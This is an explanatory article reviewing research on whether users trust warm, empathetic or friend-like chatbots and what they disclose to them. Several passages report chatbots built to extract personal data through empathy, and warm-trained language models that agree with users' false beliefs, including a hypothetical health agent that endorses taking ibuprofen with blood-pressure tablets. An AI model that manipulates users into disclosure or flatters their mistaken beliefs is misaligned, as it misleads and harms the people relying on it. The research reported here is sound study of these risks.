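Some governments now require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. These interviews suggest that such reminders will do little for privacy, since the participants already knew the chatbot wasn't human and disclosed anyway. A reminder about who can read the conversation would be more informative, because they are less likely to know that.

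The participants wanted to choose how much empathy a chatbot showed and what kind. One wanted it to agree with her when she was venting, but to stay neutral if she had quarrelled with her husband. Others wanted to turn empathy off, or to stop a chatbot from mentioning a bereavement when they only needed a quick answer. They also asked for passwords on sensitive conversations, automatic deletion, and independent checks that companies delete what they promise to.

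Interviews like these can show how people explain their behaviour, but not what caused it. Someone may choose a sympathetic chatbot because they already intend to tell a painful story, in which case the chatbot's empathy did not cause the disclosure. Cao and colleagues also recruited only people who had perceived empathy, and all 21 had used chatbots for therapy or companionship, so the study excluded people who find such chatbots irritating. The researchers relied on what participants remembered sharing, and they recommend experiments to test their ideas.

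### Do users know where their words go?

A few of those participants assumed that an empathetic chatbot would also protect their data better. One expected the makers of a chatbot designed for emotional support to make security a high priority. This is a natural guess, because the people we usually confide in, such as therapists, have to keep what we tell them confidential.

Chatbot companies generally don't have the duty of confidentiality that licensed clinicians have. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that the laws imposing that duty don't cover chatbots, and that companies have broad access to conversations users may think are private.

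Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, found the same confusion in interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots to support their mental health. Seven believed that health-privacy laws such as HIPAA protected these conversations. Seventeen had only a vague idea of what happened to their data. Some worried more about their bank details than about their emotional disclosures, which an employer or insurer could also use against them.

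Many people see some risk. Thirteen of the 21 participants worried that employers, insurers or others might obtain their conversations, and ten hid or disguised details. A woman over 65 asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a character in a book. Another participant shared most of her thoughts but removed anything that could identify her.

The ten participants said that hiding details made them far more comfortable talking about their feelings, so someone who gives a false name may describe their feelings more truthfully. Such a conversation would be less valuable to a data broker but could be more useful to a counsellor.

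Knowing about a risk doesn't always lead people to act on it. In Cao and colleagues' interviews, most participants took no steps to protect their privacy, even though some had raised the subject before the interviewer did. *Engagement-Optimized Care* reports that people who knew more about companies' data practices weren't reliably more worried or more careful. Some people may have decided the help was worth the risk. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants had needed a counsellor but couldn't afford one on a student's part-time wages.

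### Is it acceptable to design an agent for disclosure?

Doctors, social workers and survey interviewers learn how to get people to talk, and few people object. Disclosure can protect people. For example, a patient who hides their drinking may receive a drug that is dangerous with alcohol. Ten participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study found professional help too expensive or otherwise inaccessible. One was a transgender woman in a rural area with few therapists and no friends nearby. A colder chatbot might have protected her data, but it would also have taken away some of the little support she had.

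Research benefits too. Health services can't plan for alcohol problems that people won't report. Tirumala and colleagues note that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys they complete by themselves than with a human interviewer. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing such topics with an AI interviewer as with a human. Uncomfortable respondents may hang up, so comfort matters even though it doesn't guarantee truthful answers.

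One objection to friendly agents is that the same techniques work for anyone who uses them. A clinic could have an agent ask how much someone drinks in order to treat them, and a life insurer could use the same agent to ask the same question and charge them more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that chatbots can create an artificial rapport that encourages increasingly sensitive disclosures. This is worse when the user gains nothing from disclosing more.

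The insurer can argue that honest answers are fairer, because customers who hide their drinking push up the price for everyone else. This is a good reason to ask a clear question and penalise false answers, but it doesn't justify using an agent whose manner makes customers forget that their answers affect the price.

Much of the disagreement is about consent. People need accurate information to choose well what to disclose, and a third of Kwesi and colleagues' participants were wrong about the law. This weakens the defence that friendly agents can offer users a fair choice because nobody has to answer and adults may trade privacy for comfort. Users' instincts are also a poor safeguard, since people found the empathetic chatbot's questions about as justified as the ordinary one's, even though the operator had designed the empathetic one to extract their data.

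Warnings would help some users, but a message saying that the company may read everything could silence a person in crisis who has nobody else to talk to. It therefore makes sense to put most of the burden of protecting users on operators, who can collect less data, delete it sooner and accept legal duties like a clinician's.

Cao and colleagues suggest a more modest rule for the conversation itself. If someone only wants a listener, the chatbot should respond to what they said without asking for more. If it needs a detail in order to help, it should explain why and let the user refuse. This would rule out most of what the malicious chatbots did. But a strict version could do harm in medicine, where patients often mention the important symptom only when asked a second time.

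One practical test is whether users would still answer if they were told who would receive the answer and what the recipient might do with it. Most patients would probably still tell a clinic about their drinking, but few people would knowingly help a fraudster. Companion apps are harder to judge because a company that stores conversations for years may not yet know how it will use them.

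## Do people trust a warmer agent more, and is the trust deserved?

People trust a friendly agent a little more than an unfriendly one, but making a pleasant agent even warmer seems to add almost nothing. How competent the agent seems matters much more. The trust that warmth gains isn't always deserved, because language models trained to be warmer made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

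Job applicants trusted Albert slightly more than Kaya, but the two differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of warmth on trust. Several experiments published in 2026 changed fewer things at once.

### Does warmth matter as much as competence?

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, directly compared the effects of warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly young adults, talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The chatbot was instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and minimal, medium or maximal competence, which gave nine combinations. Each participant had two interactions with every combination and then rated each one from 1 to 7.

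| Change in the chatbot | Effect of warmth on trust | Effect of competence on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal to medium | +0.54 | +1.97 |
| Medium to maximal | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.34 |
| Minimal to maximal | +0.60 | +2.31 |

Competence had about four times the effect of warmth on the trust scale (2.31 ÷ 0.60 = 3.9). The test statistic, chi-squared, was about fourteen times as large for competence (290 versus 20) because it grows with roughly the square of an effect.

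The ratings suggest that the instructions changed the chatbot's warmth about as much as its competence, which a fair comparison requires. Between the minimal and maximal levels, perceived warmth rose by 2.8 points and perceived competence by 3.0.

The two impressions also affected each other. Participants rated the warmest chatbot 0.4 points more competent than the least warm one, so part of warmth's effect on trust may come from seeming competent. If perceived competence affects trust equally whatever its source, it would account for about half of the 0.6-point effect.

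The advantage of competence is probably smaller among real products. Few companies would release a chatbot that was as incompetent as possible, and going from medium to maximal competence added only a third of a point of trust (*p* = 0.049). The effect of warmth may also be overstated, because the instructions described warmth as including trustworthiness and sincerity.

Warmth raised trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one (interaction *p* = 0.90), so a friendly manner may lead people to trust bad advice somewhat more. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, which rose by 1.3 points from minimal to maximal warmth and hardly changed with competence.

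### Is it better to show understanding or to share feelings?

Kadambi and colleagues tested two kinds of empathy with another 57 people. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone thinks or needs, and affective empathy means sharing their feelings. If a patient writes that she keeps forgetting her evening tablets, an agent with cognitive empathy might reply, "Evenings sound hectic. Could you ask your doctor about taking them in the morning?" One with affective empathy might reply, "Oh no, that makes me feel worried too!"

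Trust rose by about half a point when the researchers raised cognitive empathy from minimal to medium, and no further after that. Affective empathy had no significant effect on trust (*p* = 0.58), even though it made the chatbot seem 1.3 points warmer. So people can notice that an agent is warm without trusting it more.

Cognitive empathy may have worked by making the chatbot seem more capable, since it raised perceived competence by 0.8 points. If so, it would be useful to designers of serious agents, because an agent can respond to what a patient needs without claiming any emotions.

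However, participants did not clearly tell the two kinds of empathy apart. Their ratings of how well the chatbot understood their perspective rose by 0.3 points with the instructions for cognitive empathy and by nearly 0.5 with those for affective empathy. The experiment shows that the two sets of instructions affected trust differently, but it is less clear whether feeling understood was the reason.

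### Why do some experiments find no effect on trust?

In Heppner and colleagues' 2024 experiment, social cues increased warmth but not trust. The experiment had only 168 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The larger flood-protection experiment by Yazan and colleagues also found no effect. They measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on the assistant, averaged 4.5 for both the warm and neutral versions. What they call competent trust, which covers honesty, integrity and lack of bias, averaged 4.8 for the warm versions and 4.9 for the neutral ones. Neither difference was significant. With about 200 people per style, the experiment had a good chance of detecting any effect larger than about *d* = 0.3.

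These results are compatible with Kadambi and colleagues' finding that warmth stops helping after a medium level. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth and the warm ones 5.4. An ordinary language model is already fairly friendly, so adding praise and emojis may take it from medium to high warmth. Heppner and colleagues' null result might have a similar explanation, if their plainer chatbot already seemed reasonably friendly.

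The 2026 experiments add to the older result by suggesting that warmth can raise trust when the starting point is cold, and by measuring what people do as well as what they say.

### Do people check a warm chatbot's answers less?

*The Decision to Verify*, by the same three researchers as the flood-protection study, tested how far people rely on a chatbot for facts. The 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. For the mirror question, it suggested either bottlenose dolphins, the correct answer, or Asian elephants.

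The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. They had a model write the warm answers by adding "Amazing question!", emojis and a friendly closing line to the neutral ones, so both chatbots gave the same facts. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people questioned the chatbot further, consulted another AI source or visited ordinary websites. Checking seemed to be mostly a habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look at other sources.

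People did agree more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (*p* = 0.030). The estimate was 0.72 on a logarithmic scale, which means that warmth roughly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer:

e^0.72 ≈ 2.05

For example, someone with a 40% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is very uncertain, though. The odds could have risen by only about 10%, or almost quadrupled.

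This result is weaker than the researchers suggest. They tested warmth in nine statistical models, and it was significant in only one. They emphasise that warmth mattered when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for correct answers was nearly the same (0.66, *p* = 0.057). Warmth may make people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it is right.

Oddly, the warm chatbot did not make people significantly less accurate on the questions it got wrong. This may be because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer might still have chosen another wrong one. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest drop in accuracy.

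The researchers think warmth influenced people without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and they disagreed. One said the chatbot's enthusiasm made it more trustworthy, while another complained that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The fact that the other participants didn't mention warmth doesn't prove that its influence was subconscious, since people often leave out things they noticed.

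### Is a warm assistant more persuasive?

The flood-protection experiment gives little reason to think people trust a warmer agent more. Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's warmth and its tailoring, meaning whether it explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A nurse, for example, might read a comparison between flood defences and hospital beds. Combining the two factors gave four versions of the assistant, each with 100 to 103 users.

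All four argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers measured persuasion by how much people's confidence in the experts fell on a 0-to-100 scale. They measured reliance by whether people who had first approved the experts' budget then rejected it.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
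| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The assistant that used neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Without tailoring, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by nearly eight points (*p* = 0.022). With tailoring, warmth seemed to increase the fall by four points, but that difference was not significant. Averaged over both cases, warmth made no significant difference.

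Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have made people suspect the assistant wanted to persuade them, or that emojis made it seem less competent, but they did not test either idea. The warm answers were also easier to read, and when the researchers accounted for readability, warmth alone no longer had a significant effect. So how the assistant wrote its arguments may have mattered apart from its friendliness.

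Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed people's decisions. More than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to any of the assistants, while only about 10% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. The study had no group without an assistant, so some people may have changed their minds just from thinking again. But the large difference between the two directions suggests that even a neutral assistant can influence people a great deal.

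The two experiments may have produced different results for warmth because they tested different kinds of decisions. People looking for a fact often found sources that contradicted each other, so a friendly answer might have swayed them. The budget task had no correct answer, and the city was imaginary, so a bad decision would harm nobody. The difference could also be due to chance, because the first experiment found only weak evidence for an effect of warmth.

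### Can friendliness help people complete a task?

Relying on an agent is useful when the agent is right. In *Mind the Style*, 470 people in the United States had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with 15 buildings. About a third each got help from a friendly chatbot, a direct chatbot, or written step-by-step instructions. Both chatbots gave correct directions along the same route.

With the friendly chatbot, 76% of people found the embassy, compared with 62% for the direct one. People were also more satisfied with the friendly conversation (*d* = 0.36), but they did not rate the friendly chatbot as significantly more helpful or natural.

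The friendly chatbot may have helped for reasons other than its warmth. It was instructed to repeat directions when someone seemed confused, and it sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. A serious agent could do both. Isolating the effect of warmth would require giving the direct chatbot the same instruction to repeat directions.

Written instructions worked best. The researchers suggest that asking a chatbot questions and reading its replies took effort that following a simple list didn't. For a task like this, whether to use a chatbot at all may matter more than whether the chatbot is friendly or direct.

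Satisfaction was also a poor guide to success. People who chose the wrong building were not significantly less satisfied than those who chose the right one, probably because nobody told them whether they were right. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than other people but less likely to find the embassy.

### Are warmer models less accurate?

In the experiments on checking and persuasion, the warm and neutral agents gave the same facts or arguments. Real warm agents may also say different things than neutral ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by training five language models to be warmer in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

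They took real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then trained each of the five models, which ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters judged the trained models warmer than the originals.

The researchers gave the original and warm models the same questions, 500 from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones. The warm models made more errors on every test:

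| Subject of the test | Average increase in errors |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 percentage points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 percentage points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 percentage points |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, so a model that used to get 20 out of 100 questions wrong would now get about 27 wrong. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on every test was below 10 points.

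*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers by the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and suggest that it can bring relief. A patient who believed this could delay calling an ambulance.

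Ibrahim and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

The warm models fell further behind the original models in accuracy when the user sounded sad. Adding a sentence that expressed sadness widened the gap from 7.4 to 11.9 points, even when the user stated no false belief. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Agents that encourage people to confide may therefore give their least accurate answers to the users who share their troubles.

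### Is warmth itself to blame?

Training a model on anything new can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training in general can't explain why the warm models did worse.

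The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but accounting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that used only such tests could miss the problem.

However, warmth in this study included "validating language" as well as empathy and informal wording. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also learn to validate their beliefs, although a good doctor can do the first without the second. The results show a risk of training models in this style, but don't prove that every friendly agent has to be less accurate. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same training.

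Many designers use instructions instead of training to make an agent warm. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reported that telling two of the models to be warm also led to more errors. The increases were smaller and less consistent than after training, but reached 12 to 14 points when users stated a false belief. A single line asking for friendliness may therefore be less risky than retraining, but it still needs testing.

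If a warm model makes more mistakes and people are also more likely to accept them, the two effects multiply:

share of answers that mislead = share that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

Suppose a neutral agent gets 20% of its answers wrong, and people accept 40% of those wrong answers. It would mislead them 8 times in 100. If warmth raised the error rate to 27% and acceptance of wrong answers to 58%, as in the examples above, the agent would mislead them about 16 times in 100. The true increase could be much smaller, because nobody has measured both effects in one experiment and the evidence for greater acceptance is weak. The extra errors alone would still raise the figure to about 11 in 100.

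A designer could avoid some of this risk by separating the facts from the tone, as *The Decision to Verify* did. One model would write a plain answer, another would make it friendlier, and a final check would compare the two. This should prevent the warmer wording from changing the facts, but it wouldn't correct mistakes in the plain answer.

### When do liking, trust and reliance come apart?

Liking an agent, trusting it and relying on it can each occur without the others, though researchers often treat them as the same. None of them shows that trust is justified, because that depends on whether the agent is as competent, honest and well-meaning as the user believes.

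Suppose a patient, Nadia, takes tablets for high blood pressure. She has a bad headache and tells a cheerful health agent that she thinks ibuprofen is safe with her tablets. The agent sympathises and agrees, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of the drugs that treat it.

| | What it means | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Enjoying the agent's company | High: she finds it kind |
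| Stated trust | Saying that it is competent, honest and well-meaning | Low: she gives it 3 out of 7 in a survey |
| Reliance | Acting on what it says | High: she takes the ibuprofen, because the pharmacy is closed |
| Justified trust | Trust that the agent's actual qualities support | Low: the agent agreed with a mistake |

In a survey, Nadia would seem suitably cautious, but her caution doesn't protect her. A more serious agent might have annoyed her by asking which tablets she takes, but it might also have given her better advice.

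Telling users to be more suspicious would help only some of the time. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong but better when it was right. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether it was right or wrong. People need to know when to trust an agent, and they can learn very little about that from its tone.

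Accuracy is only part of what makes trust justified. Users trusted the empathetic, data-collecting chatbot about as much as an ordinary one, and it could have answered every question correctly while collecting their personal data against their interests. A hospital choosing a health agent should therefore find out who receives the conversations, and test the agent with questions from patients who are sad or mistaken as well as with standard medical questions.

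## Do people trust an agent that resembles a friend, a counsellor or themselves?

People trust an agent more when it shares their opinions. There is much weaker evidence that they trust it more when it acts like a friend, has a personality like theirs, or appears to share their gender or race.

These resemblances can occur together or separately. A health chatbot that presents itself as a former patient takes the role of a peer and has a background like the user's, but may have a completely different personality. A designer can choose one role for all users, but has to know something about each user to match their personality or background.

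### Did applicants see Kaya as a friend?

Li and colleagues asked applicants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much their interviewer was like a friend and how much like a counsellor. Kaya scored 2.74 as a friend and Albert 2.39, a small but significant difference (*d* of about 0.3). They scored nearly the same as counsellors, with 3.15 for Kaya and 3.20 for Albert.

Applicants therefore found both agents more like counsellors than friends, although the designers had intended that role only for Albert. They rated Kaya as more like a friend than Albert, but their trust ratings leaned towards Albert. This is a weak test of whether people trust friend-like agents, because even Kaya scored below the middle of the scale for resembling a friend. Applicants may find it hard to see any interviewer as a friend when it works for the employer.

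### Do people trust a friend more than a servant?

A better test gives an agent one role for some people and another for the rest. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) did this with 132 students in Shanghai, who played an investment game with a chatbot called Tobi. In each of seven rounds, they received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to let Tobi invest in digital art. The researchers arranged for the investments to lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

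The friend-like Tobi spoke casually, called the participant "friend" and discussed decisions as an equal. The servant-like Tobi spoke formally, called the participant "master" and humbly carried out orders. Research assistants in a nearby room typed the messages for both versions from scripts.

| | Friend | Servant | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins entrusted in round 1 | 76.0 | 65.7 | Yes |
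| Coins entrusted in round 2 | 82.4 | 69.2 | Yes |
| Trust rating after round 1 (0 to 10) | 7.25 | 7.55 | No |
| Fall in trust rating after the first loss | 1.53 | 2.58 | Yes |
| Overall trust at the end (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.74 | No |

Students relied more on the friend from the first round (*d* of about 0.5), but they didn't say they trusted it more. The researchers conclude that friendship reduces the damage when an agent fails, but their results support this only for the ratings. After the first loss, students cut their investments by similar amounts with both versions, and neither version regained trust significantly faster.

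The servant may also have put people off by calling them "master" while giving investment advice. The experiment had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether the friend gained trust or the servant lost it. Albert was reserved but never submissive, so this result doesn't contradict his slight lead over Kaya. An agent may need to sound at least equal to the user, as both Albert and the friendly Tobi did, before people will act on its advice.

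### Is an expert or a peer better for a health chatbot?

*The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles* (Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues, 2022) compared four roles that people meet in healthcare. The chatbot offered coaching to people who wanted to change something about their personality. It spoke as a university institute, an experienced psychotherapist called Dr. Change, a former participant called Milo or Mila, or the user's own inner voice.

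The researchers randomly assigned 202 people to one of these roles and measured their bond with it, which includes liking, closeness and trust. Role made no significant difference overall (*p* = 0.88), but it did seem to matter for some age groups. Among people under 40, the bond with the inner voice was about a point weaker than the bond with the institute. People aged 40 or over responded to the inner voice much more warmly than younger people did. No other pair of roles differed significantly within either age group, so the study doesn't show that older people generally prefer a closer role.

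Another 49 people chose a role for themselves, and 29 of them picked the peer. Their bond with it averaged 5.28, compared with 4.54 among people who had been given the peer at random. Choosing may have strengthened the bond, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the random group included people who would have preferred another role. If choice itself had no effect, and 59% of the random group were natural peer-choosers who also averaged 5.28, the others would have to average about 3.5:

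(0.59 × 5.28) + (0.41 × 3.5) ≈ 4.5

That would be a very large gap between the two kinds of people, so preference probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. The estimate is rough, though, because there were only 29 choosers.

A close role may also work better once people have had time to get used to it. Cox and colleagues presented a chatbot either as a stranger that would forget the conversation or as a familiar companion that would remember it. People were not consistently more comfortable disclosing to the companion, but they felt more at ease with it when the first session asked for facts and the second for emotions.

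In everyday use, people tell companions more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in more than 35% of users' turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. But nobody assigned these roles, and people who want company probably have more reason to talk about their own lives than people who want a spreadsheet formula.

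### Do people prefer an agent like themselves or an opposite?

According to the similarity-attraction hypothesis in psychology, we like people who resemble us because they are easier to understand and seem to confirm that our way of seeing things is sensible. According to the rival complementarity view, we get on best with people whose traits fit ours, as when a talker meets a listener. A shy user should therefore prefer a quiet agent if the first view is right and an outgoing one if the second is.

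In early research, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people favoured a computer whose personality matched their own. But Isbister and Nass later found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own, according to the literature review in *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025).

Newer experiments also have conflicting results. *Exploring the Influence of Perceived Extroversion in Embodied Virtual Agents* (Lithoxoidou, Stamos and colleagues, 2025) used facial expressions and posture to make animated agents seem more or less extraverted. Its 382 participants trusted agents more when the agents' level of extraversion was similar to their own, but did not like them significantly more. This is hard to explain with a theory about attraction, which would predict an effect on liking first.

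*We are all Individuals* (Lim, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) found no gain in trust when a robot's personality was similar to the user's or different from it. In the study, 202 people watched videos of an extraverted robot barista, which spoke quickly and loudly, and an introverted one, which spoke slowly and quietly. The extraverted robot was trusted more by 125 people and the introverted one by 77, and viewers' own introversion or extraversion made no significant difference. People may expect a barista to be outgoing, which would mean that the robot's fit with its job mattered more than its similarity to the viewer.

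In the largest experiment, people on average trusted an agent slightly more when its personality was the opposite of their own. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The researchers instructed the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal. Introverts and extraverts trusted the extraverted model equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a model that was also quiet.

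Sharing the user's opinion mattered much more for trust than having a similar personality. The standardised coefficients were 0.22 for agreement and −0.07 for similar personality, where 0 means no link. People also rated a model that agreed with them as warmer and more competent, so an agent could seem warm by agreeing with the user, even without emoji.

People most trusted a model that agreed with them and also found it more persuasive, yet their opinions moved more after they talked to one that disagreed. Some of that movement may not be persuasion. People who give an extreme answer in one survey tend to give a milder one in the next, which would look as if the opposing model had persuaded them.

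### Why is a good match hard to measure?

Rahman and Desai compared whole personalities instead of one trait. They had 150 people plan a trip with an agent that expressed five broad traits at a low, medium or high level. They then calculated how far each user was from the agent:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits)

People whose personalities were closer to their agent's gave it better ratings, including for trust. However, the researchers assigned only the agents, not how closely each agent matched its user. For example, if a user scores 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3 on five scales from 1 to 5, and the medium agent scores 3 on everything, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. The same user is 3.7 away from an agent that scores 5 on everything and 5.5 away from one that scores 1 on everything.

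Most people have fairly moderate personality scores, so the medium agent will be their closest match. It also got the best ratings overall. People may have liked it because it resembled them, or because anyone would find an agent with extreme traits tiresome.

Gnewuch, Yu and Maedche (2020), in *The Effect of Perceived Similarity in Dominance on Customer Self-Disclosure to Chatbots*, studied a trait closer to Albert's assertiveness. Their 205 participants used a shopping chatbot that was either submissive or dominant, and the dominant version used many commands and confident statements. People who felt that the chatbot was about as dominant as they were disclosed more, because they were more likely to accept its advice. Compliance could also explain some of what looked like confiding in Albert. But the participants in this study disclosed details such as an email address, which takes little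 courage.

In the job interviews, how similar applicants found the agent's personality to their own did not significantly predict how much they listened to it (*p* of about 0.09). Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that people prefer a computer whose personality matches their own. But their analysis held trust constant, so it could have hidden a benefit if similarity makes people listen by first making them trust the agent.

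Even where a match helps, other things may help more. *In the Agent we trust!* (Hanna and Richards, 2015) studied 55 people working on a shared task with a virtual teammate. The information the teammate offered affected trust more than its personality did. Similarly, competence had a much stronger effect than warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. This makes sense on a team, where a friendly partner is no use if it gives the wrong directions.

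### Does it help if an interviewer looks like the applicant?

Lau, Stark and colleagues (*Skin-Deep Bias*, 2026) tested this in a simulated job interview. Each of 215 people in the UK, Germany and the United States spoke for about three minutes to a lifelike video interviewer that ran on a language model. The interviewer was a Black or white man or woman, and matched the participant's race, gender, both or neither. Afterwards, the interviewer rejected every participant, whatever they had said.

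Matching had no detectable effect on trust. The averages for the four groups ranged only from 5.44 to 5.53 out of 7. It did affect how people interpreted the rejection:

| Interviewer shared the participant's | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Race and gender | 2.92 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Neither | 2.90 |

People whose interviewer was of a different race were also more inclined to think their ethnicity had affected how it treated them (2.19 versus 1.82 out of 5, *p* = 0.027). Both averages were low, so most people didn't suspect this.

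The fairness result is puzzling, because people who shared neither race nor gender with the interviewer found the outcome as fair as those who shared both. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues invite more scrutiny. The result could also be due to chance, since the evidence was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.030) and the researchers tested many outcomes.

The timing also limits what the study can show about trust. Participants rated their trust before the rejection, when they had no reason to feel badly treated. A mismatch might have mattered more afterwards, when they were looking for an explanation.

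Each combination of race and gender also had only one face, so there were two faces of each race. Participants trusted the Black interviewers' competence and reliability slightly more than the white interviewers' (5.64 against 5.28), but this could be due to the particular faces rather than their race.

Research on gender alone gives no simple rule for matching agents to users either. The apparent benefit of a same-gender agent in the interviews with Kaya and Albert may be due to the uneven mix of men and women. In a counselling study described in *From robots to chatbots*, people felt more companionship with a chatbot of the opposite gender. When Nißen and colleagues let people choose, 16 of 19 women picked a female character, but fewer than half the men (10 of 22) picked a male one.

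### Did the applicants' own personalities matter?

To find out, Li and colleagues combined the 35 traits their software estimated into seven groups and looked for links between the groups and each applicant's ratings and behaviour.

| Applicants who seemed more | With Kaya | With Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | Trusted the agent more | Trusted the agent more |
| Open to new experiences | Trusted the agent more | No significant link |
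| Anxious and emotional | Confided less | No significant link |
| Agreeable | Listened more | No significant link |
| Extraverted | No significant link | Tried less to impress |
| Neurotic | No significant link | Tried less to impress |

The researchers analysed each agent separately and did not test whether the links differed between them, so this table is not good evidence that recruiters should have anxious applicants talk to Albert. A link can be statistically significant with one agent and fall just short with the other, even if the two links are almost equally strong.

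The published figures show how little the contrast proves. With Kaya, each extra unit of anxiety went with a confiding score 0.26 points lower, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate, was about 0.13. The test for a difference between two links is:

*z* = (link with Kaya − link with Albert) ÷ √(standard error for Kaya² + standard error for Albert²)

If anxiety had no link with confiding in Albert, and the estimate for him was equally precise, *z* would be about 1.4 (0.26 ÷ 0.18, ignoring the minus sign). It has to reach about 2 to be significant. The data could therefore show a clear difference between the agents only if anxious applicants had confided more in Albert than calm applicants did. The same calculation for agreeableness and listening gives about 1.6, which is also too small to be significant.

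The links were weak. Anxiety accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in how much people confided in Kaya, and agreeableness for about 3.1% of the variation in how much they listened. With seven groups of traits, four outcomes and two agents, there were 56 possible links, and about three would be significant by chance. Li and colleagues found seven, so some are probably real, but we can't tell which. They also used stepwise regression, which keeps the traits that best fit the data and so tends to make their links look stronger than they are.

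The traits are also uncertain, because they came from Juji's own software rather than a personality test. The researchers acknowledge that the software needed further validation. They had checked its reliability on 100,000 Twitter and Facebook users, but a reliability check tests whether a measure is consistent, not whether it is accurate.

The agent may also have influenced the measurement. If Kaya's chat about films that made her cry drew emotional words from applicants, the software could have rated them as more emotional than it would have after an interview with Albert. The group labelled "anxious applicants" might then consist partly of people who had responded to Kaya with emotional words.

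A separate survey gives some support for the idea that trust depends on the user. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and Golino, 2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans about how much they trusted language models. Trust was higher among people who were more extraverted or open to experience, and lower among those who were more neurotic. These findings might help a company predict who will be wary of its chatbot, but they don't show which personality the chatbot should have.

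### Should designers fit an agent's personality to each user?

Li and colleagues argue for "hyper-personalized" agents that work out a user's traits during a conversation and adapt to them. The evidence so far doesn't justify this. It would have to show that different people do better with different agents, not just that people differ.

Suppose calm users give a warm agent 4.0 for trust and a serious one 4.2, while anxious users give them 3.0 and 3.2. Anxious users trust both agents much less, but the serious agent is the better choice for everybody. Personalisation helps only if some users trust the warm agent more.

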